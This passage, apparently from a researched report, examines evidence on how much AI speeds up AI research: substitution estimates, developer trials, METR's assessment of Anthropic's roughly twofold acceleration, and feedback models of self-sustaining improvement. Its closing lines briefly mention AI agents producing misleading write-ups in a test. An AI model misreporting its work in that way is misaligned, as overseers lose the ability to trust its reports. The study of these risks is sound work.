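If labour grows fourfold, the weights matter more than the choice between 0.5 and 2. But that choice determines almost all of the result if labour grows a hundredfold, which is what people have in mind when they imagine a laboratory full of automated researchers.

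### Evidence on substitution

The most direct attempt to estimate σ, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), gave two nearly opposite answers. It looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages by raising compute per employee by more than 1%, σ is above 1. One estimate was 2.58, which would mean that a company short of compute could make up for much of the shortage with more labour, for example by designing experiments more carefully.

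They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They did this because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so useful experiments need more compute as models grow. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean fixed proportions.

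Both results come from the same 27 observations, and many of the inputs are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

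*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), also describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these methods.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a large number of fast automated researchers to make much more. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that labour hardly matters at present, but it doesn't follow that adding many more researchers would greatly increase progress. If the elasticity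 of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5, a laboratory with a hundredth of the staff would produce about 2% as much, while one with a hundred times the staff would produce less than twice as much.

A company could settle much of this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiment or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

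### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied this kind of model to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If coding and other work combine in the way labour and compute did in the square-root model, then:

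researcher uplift = 8^½ ≈ 2.8

This falls between the 1.8 and 4.5 of the earlier example, as a gain in value should.

Kwa's estimate of uplift hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for other work. (This elasticity is separate from the one between labour and compute.) If they substitute badly, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move time away from coding, so producing eight times the code would require each hour of coding to become about 23 times as productive. The time this frees for other work brings uplift to 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, researchers would move most of their time into coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up per hour would be enough to produce the same code, and uplift would be 2.91.

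The two effects cancel almost exactly because of the number eight. Near an elasticity of 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is proportional to

−ln M + (ln M)² / 2

where *M* is the increase in code. This is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. Kwa also rules out fixed proportions, since code output could then no more than double, however fast the coding became.

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than critical code. When Kwa accounted for this, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5.

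Kwa says that others at METR disagree. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of two plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which group of people the figure describes.

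Kwa had considered both problems. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then to eight times. Kwa notes that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain much of the later increase.

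That is a good reply on wordiness, but Kwa's reply on low-value code is weaker. Kwa argues that people rarely get more than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of ordinary coding, or they wouldn't bother with it. That minimum is so low that Rush's objection could still hold. The argument also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, which Kwa calls "somewhat dubious", partly because coding with agents is fun.

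The assumed share of researchers' time spent coding before AI matters more than the elasticity that Kwa examines. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%, and an uplift above two requires a share of more than a third. Anthropic could check the share from its own records, and it could also separate research code from product code. If most of the extra code went into products, research gained less.

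Any help with reading, writing or planning, however, would raise the estimate. Speeding up everything except coding by a factor of just 1.3 would raise it from 2.8 to 3.2.

### METR's trials with developers

These calculations infer a speed-up from what people produce. A randomised trial measures it more directly, and the best-known one found that AI slowed its participants down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on projects averaging over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to work through 246 real tasks of their own, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

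The developers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, generating more code or splitting a job into smaller pieces couldn't by itself make AI look productive. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

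Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI also had less to add because they knew their projects so well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

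The trial's results are from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying them to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. They are very weak evidence of how much Claude Fable 5.2 helps an engineer today. The trial still matters because people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both results are consistent with no effect.

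METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown a large gain. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Recording time had become difficult too, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

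METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. That is probably true, but the claim is stronger than the intervals support, and METR bases it largely on developer interviews and surveys. The update proposed shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and experiments in which each person uses AI for all tasks or none. The second design would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would make keen AI users even less willing to join. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research that runs to November 2026, includes no newer trial of developers.

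METR has meanwhile tried cheaper methods. It had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person (METR, 2026). METR treats this as a loose upper limit on real uplift, because it covers only work that staff chose to give to Claude, including some they would never have done by hand.

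### How far to trust self-reported uplift

In the first trial, developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed were about 40 percentage points too favourable. They could judge task length fairly well, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how their work with AI compared with the same work done without it. Anthropic's staff had to make the same comparison when they estimated a fourfold uplift.

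The trial is a reason to treat self-reported speedups as probably too high, but it doesn't show by how much. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast and were really working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of four by 1.5 gives 2.7, but nobody knows whether the error stays in proportion as tools improve and people get used to them. It could now be larger or smaller.

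Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a later survey, between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys were thinking about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would give a higher figure, like the one for speed.

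Even the answers about value may be inflated. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, though in a different group. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

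METR recommends that surveys ask about value and put the question to managers or people who study productivity. It also suggests asking respondents what they would accept to give up AI, then taking it away from some of them for a month so that the answer has consequences. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised an earlier survey by the company for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

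For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, estimates of uplift range from the staff's four down to Redwood Research's low-confidence guess of 1.55. Cunningham and colleagues consider four "very likely to be an overestimate". The table converts three of the estimates into research output with compute fixed, using the simple model and different weights for labour:

| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Output if labour's weight is 0.3 | Output if it is 0.5 | Output if it is 0.7 |
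|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Redwood Research | 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Redwood's low uplift combined with a high weight on labour gives slightly more output than Kwa's higher uplift combined with a low weight. Even a perfect survey of researchers would therefore leave the effect on research very uncertain until companies also measure how much their progress depends on compute.

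## Measuring the speed-up of a whole company

Estimating research output from researchers' uplift requires assumptions about compute. Another approach is to measure a developer's acceleration, which is how many times faster its finished models improve than in an earlier reference period. This requires no staff survey or formula for combining labour with compute. But the result reflects everything that changed at the company, so AI's contribution has to be worked out separately, which is harder.

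In the assessment it released on 5 November 2026, METR tried to estimate how much the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had changed and how much of that change AI had caused. For the first estimate, it chose a scale of capability, fitted one trend to Anthropic's models up to October 2025 and another to the models since then, and divided the second slope by the first.

METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks from 12 August and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR had better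 access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track two and a half years of progress, because any test is either so hard that the models of early 2024 fail nearly all of it or so easy that those of late 2026 pass nearly all of it. An index solves this by linking many tests through the models that were scored on more than one.

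Epoch AI maintains the best-known example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula, which in slightly expanded form is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In an example from Lewis, which takes *a* as 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is 2 units above its difficulty, and a model that scores 27% on the same benchmark is 1 unit below, so the two models are 3 units apart. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. The method tolerates gaps in the data, according to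 *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so a model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI now sets GPT-5 at 150, but an earlier version of the scale put it at 2.7. Calling a model that scores 165 "10% better" than GPT-5 would therefore be meaningless. Only the differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful, and METR's method uses only those.

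METR used Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, which applies the same method but adds the company's own benchmarks. When Anthropic introduced the AECI in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Little data connects the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared.

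One advantage of internal benchmarks is that other developers can't train on them, but Anthropic picks them, knows them well and may improve its models on the same kinds of task.

### Two slopes and their ratio

METR's reference period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. In its main analysis, AECI scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as they did in that period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it previously made in two.

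The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. When METR tried other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. This wider range better reflects what the benchmarks can establish by themselves.

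A single large jump raises the average slope for a while, even if progress before and after it is no faster than in the past. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was such a jump and that nothing else had changed. Adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. METR placed unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic staff could start using them.

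When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and be a reason to distrust the 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are misleading and Anthropic's own trend is the better guide to its progress. A third possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors.

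Readers can try a crude version of the calculation on Epoch AI's public scores. The table joins the first and last model of each period with a straight line, using models released by July 2026:

| Models compared | Earlier rate (points a year) | Recent rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then to Claude Fable 5 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| The same, but ending with Claude Opus 5 | 12.9 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
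| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then to Claude Fable 5 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 Pro, then to GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.2 | 21.1 | 1.4 |

Small choices in the calculation change the ratio a lot. Ending with Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, reduces it from 1.7 to 1.4. Starting the earlier period in February 2025 raises it to 2.6, because Claude improved slowly over the next seven months. METR gives that slow stretch as one reason its own figure could be too high. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166, and that uncertainty alone could put the original 1.7 anywhere between 1.4 and 2.1. Fitting a line through every record-setting Claude model in each period, which is closer to METR's method, gives about 1.4.

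OpenAI's ratio is just as fragile. It drops from 1.4 to 0.9 if the recent period ends in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Sol is not one of the "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer. Epoch AI describes the frontier across all developers as a straight line since September 2024, rising 14 points a year. So the public evidence up to mid-2026 is compatible with a moderate acceleration or none. The case for a doubling depends on Anthropic's index, its unreleased models and other evidence that METR saw.

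Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer or a language model can grade. METR says it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The assessors' expectations don't seem to explain the result. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

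### Whether every point is the same size

Dividing one slope by another makes sense only if a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis, writing three months before METR's assessment came out, argues that nothing guarantees this. The size of that gain depends on the curve the index's designers chose to connect scores with capability.

Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. The curve in the formula above puts them at 0, 1 and 2, so progress is steady. A curve based on the Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with much fatter tails, converts the same scores to 0, 0.89 and 2.54, so progress seems 1.9 times as fast in the second year as in the first.

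The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice, and Lewis accepts that more ordinary alternatives would leave the broad picture intact. A plain ranking of the models correlates at about 0.97 with their ECI scores, so the finding that models have improved since 2023 should not depend much on the curve. The correlation is much less reassuring for METR's question, which concerns a change of slope over a single year, because the choice of curve does affect such fine details.

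Saturation makes this worse. On the standard curve, a rise from 95% to 98% counts more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. METR says Claude is nearing the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, where a few questions can move the index a lot, and some of those questions may have faulty answer keys.

The benchmarks also change, because people design new tests to separate the models of their day. A test that covers only a narrow band of ability will show large gains for small improvements, so if recent tests cover narrower bands than older ones, progress will seem to speed up. The fit can correct for this by estimating how sharply each benchmark separates models, but the correction assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis considers that assumption dubious, and it seems especially hard to defend for an index that mixes hundreds of private tests with public ones.

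One could reply that other measures agree, since Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in 2024. Lewis answers that several measures can share a fault, so their agreement may not count as independent support. The finding also concerns a change early in METR's reference period, so it can't confirm a further acceleration after October 2025. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

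METR's better reply is that its judgement doesn't rest on the index alone, because it also saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers can measure such progress by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed result, and needing half as much means the same thing in 2024 as in 2026. Lewis's objection would largely not apply to a doubling measured this way. However, these estimates are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

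### How much of the change AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the rate would then be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be:

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

With the same share, AI's factor would be only 1.2 if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and 2.1 if it were 3. The calculation leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025. A factor of 1.7 is at least compatible with the staff surveys, since an uplift of just under three would produce it in the simple square-root model with fixed compute.

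A cause can make the slope steeper only if the cause itself changed. Growth in Anthropic's training compute at its old rate, for instance, would already be reflected in the earlier trend. METR looked for faster growth in training compute and confidently ruled it out as the explanation. This is METR's firmest finding about causes, and it matters because more compute is the most familiar reason for a better model. The finding doesn't rule out that Anthropic devoted more compute to experiments.

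Hiring is harder to dismiss, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so new staff can explain a steeper slope only if the research teams began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good. METR had headcount data, but its published account doesn't include an estimate of how much hiring contributed. Some of the speed-up may also have come from a run of good ideas that owed little to AI.

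METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This is plausible because the models available in late 2025 were much weaker. But it also means that AI may not be the main cause of the change in slope, which is the clearest feature of the benchmark data.

The interviews suggest how AI could have produced the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". So far, then, most of the effect comes from AI helping people. METR gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated their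 personal speed-up at about twelvefold.

The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the figure. Even an accurate slope would not have settled the question, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been like in October 2026 without AI.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures of progress, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and of forecasts for future models.

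Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but repeated Anthropic's argument that the details could help its competitors. If Anthropic has found a way to double its rate of progress, that argument must be at least partly true. But outsiders cannot test it, and it would also justify withholding evidence that embarrassed the company.

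Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right about METR's view, since its team settled on a figure near 2 when the benchmarks were consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not include a single decisive number.

Readers can repeat a rough version of the slope calculation on public models, as above, and check whether METR's reasoning is consistent. But the conclusion depends most on the scores of unreleased models and the reasons for the 80%, which readers can't check. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

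The credibility of that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its criticism may be restrained. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would not have changed the estimate of acceleration, but its cancellation shows that Anthropic decided what METR could examine.

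### The August risk report and the factor of two

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. It rated the risk from automated research and development as "low". A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic did so less confidently than before, because models had saturated its best tests for that risk. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

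METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

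The public statement was not necessarily false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it as comparing Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI, while METR's factor of two compares progress with the past, whatever the cause of the change. METR's figures imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in October, still below two. But the public version left out that the company thought it might have passed the mark, so a reader who saw only "not yet" could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was well short of it.

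A factor of two matters because Anthropic has made it a warning threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
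2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

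Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In the filing for its stock market listing, made in the same week as METR's assessment, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The policy's wording is compatible with both positions. It requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's 80% easily satisfies that. An expected doubling is also enough, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait to measure one. The first condition is harder to judge because it concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and because the two use different baselines. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. This could be higher than METR's average for March 2024 to October 2025, which includes Claude's slow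 months in 2025, and a higher baseline would bring the ratio below two. On the other hand, AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, so part of METR's reference period may be too late for the policy's baseline. Removing that help would lower the baseline and raise the ratio. Anthropic could resolve much of this by publishing the baseline rate it uses and the dates it covers.

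## When each gain makes the next one come sooner

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to. That could be a one-off gain or the start of what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising without growth in human labour or training compute. One measurement of speed can't distinguish the two, so economists have turned to modelling the feedback from each gain to the next.

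### The simplest model

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and let *C* be all the research effort that has gone into raising it so far. The model connects them with a power law:

A = C^r

The exponent *r* is the returns to research effort, or how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the company adds effort at a rate proportional to *A*. But each doubling of efficiency also takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Dividing the growth in the effort needed by the growth in the effort supplied gives:

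length of the next doubling = length of the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Above 1, doublings get shorter, and below 1, they get longer. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months:

| Returns to research effort (r) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 39 months | 53 years |
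| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 6.2 months | 3.2 months | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.5, an endless series of doublings would take only 58 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency in under five years, which is impossible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite systems typically bend such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether early doublings will get shorter than for predicting where they will end.

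The starting speed matters too. Chan and colleagues calculate that research would go ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years of full automation if *r* stayed at the levels estimated from past AI progress. In the simple model with *r* = 1.5, a tenfold speedup takes 4.4 years if the first doubling takes 12 months, and 1.5 years if it takes about four months.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

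The table assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that people still do 10% of the work at the start, that nobody can skip this work and that they never get faster at it. With *r* at 1.5, successive doublings then take 12, 10.8, 10.7, 11.7 and 14.5 months. Doublings stop getting shorter after the third because the AI researchers soon spend most of their time waiting for people. If the human share is 1%, doublings keep getting shorter until the sixth, which takes about 5.4 months.

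*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets a given stock of chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If a company needs people to choose its experiments because its model chooses badly, running more copies of that model won't remove the bottleneck.

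Compute is the other large assumption. In the simple formula for combining labour and compute, labour has a weight *w*, and output grows by 2^w when labour doubles and compute stays fixed. The rule for doublings becomes:

length of the next doubling = length of the last doubling × 2^(1/r − w)

Doublings now get shorter only if *r* × *w* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 13.5 and 15.1 months, so the compute limit alone turns acceleration into a slowdown. With Redwood Research's preferred weight of 0.55, *r* would have to be above 1.8 for doublings to get shorter.

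The limit is milder if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, since a researcher who can learn as much from a run half the size has in effect twice the compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Nobody has established whether they must, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well labour can replace compute conflict because they make different assumptions about this. In practice compute isn't fixed, because revenue from better models buys more chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to work more slowly.

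Some steps take time no matter how many researchers a company has. At *r* = 1.5, the seventh doubling in the simple model takes three months, which is about as long as a large training run can take today. A company might avoid waiting for new training runs by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model could improve this way.

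AI may speed up only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the kernels that do the arithmetic on a chip run at 50% of their possible efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit if AI keeps making only half of the training process cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining work.

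### How large the returns are

No company has fully automated its research, so estimates of *r* come from the history of research by people. One common method divides the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the inputs, as Erdil and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey of such methods, *Estimating Idea Production*.

In the best-known work of this kind, the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers in fields as different as agriculture, computer hardware and drug development. The simple model already includes this effect, so the finding doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. If effort arrives at a constant rate and *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.6 times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter only because automated effort grows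 along with efficiency. Chip designers and crop scientists never had that advantage, because better chips and seeds didn't increase the number of researchers working on them.

Most central estimates for software are above 1. Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, found values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 by Erdil and colleagues, drawn from areas such as computer vision and computer chess.

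These numbers are much less certain than they look. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in AI's algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models up to tenfold. Their estimates of staff growth at leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold. Combining 2.5-fold efficiency growth with the fastest staff growth gives an *r* of about 0.83, while tenfold efficiency growth with the slowest staff growth gives 3.3. If the number of chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, is a better measure of research effort than staff, the lower figure falls to 0.77. The method also assumes that doubling the effort of AI systems doing research would have the same effect as doubling the effort of people.

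Even when *r* is correctly estimated to be above 1, how fast progress would speed up also depends on how much researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Because of this duplication, twice as many people produce less than twice the progress. *GATE* assumes by default that doubling the effort at any one time raises the rate of progress by only about 32%. If *r* is 1.25, a doubling that takes 12 months would then be followed by one that takes 11.4 months, compared with 10.4 in the simple model. The threshold for acceleration is still an *r* of 1, but the acceleration would be slow enough at first to be hard to notice.

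### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if it is above one and dies out if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system. σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 8%, half of that benefit remains, and further progress becomes 5% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.8, so the effect fades with each cycle. If three-quarters remains, the number is 1.2 and the effect compounds.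 The reproduction number equals *r* in the simple model and *r* × *w* with a compute limit.

In Burtsev's version, a company could cross the threshold without a smarter model, just by getting better at checking and using what its agents produce. People can stay involved if they can review the work quickly. Misleading write-ups, like those in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, make the threshold harder to reach.

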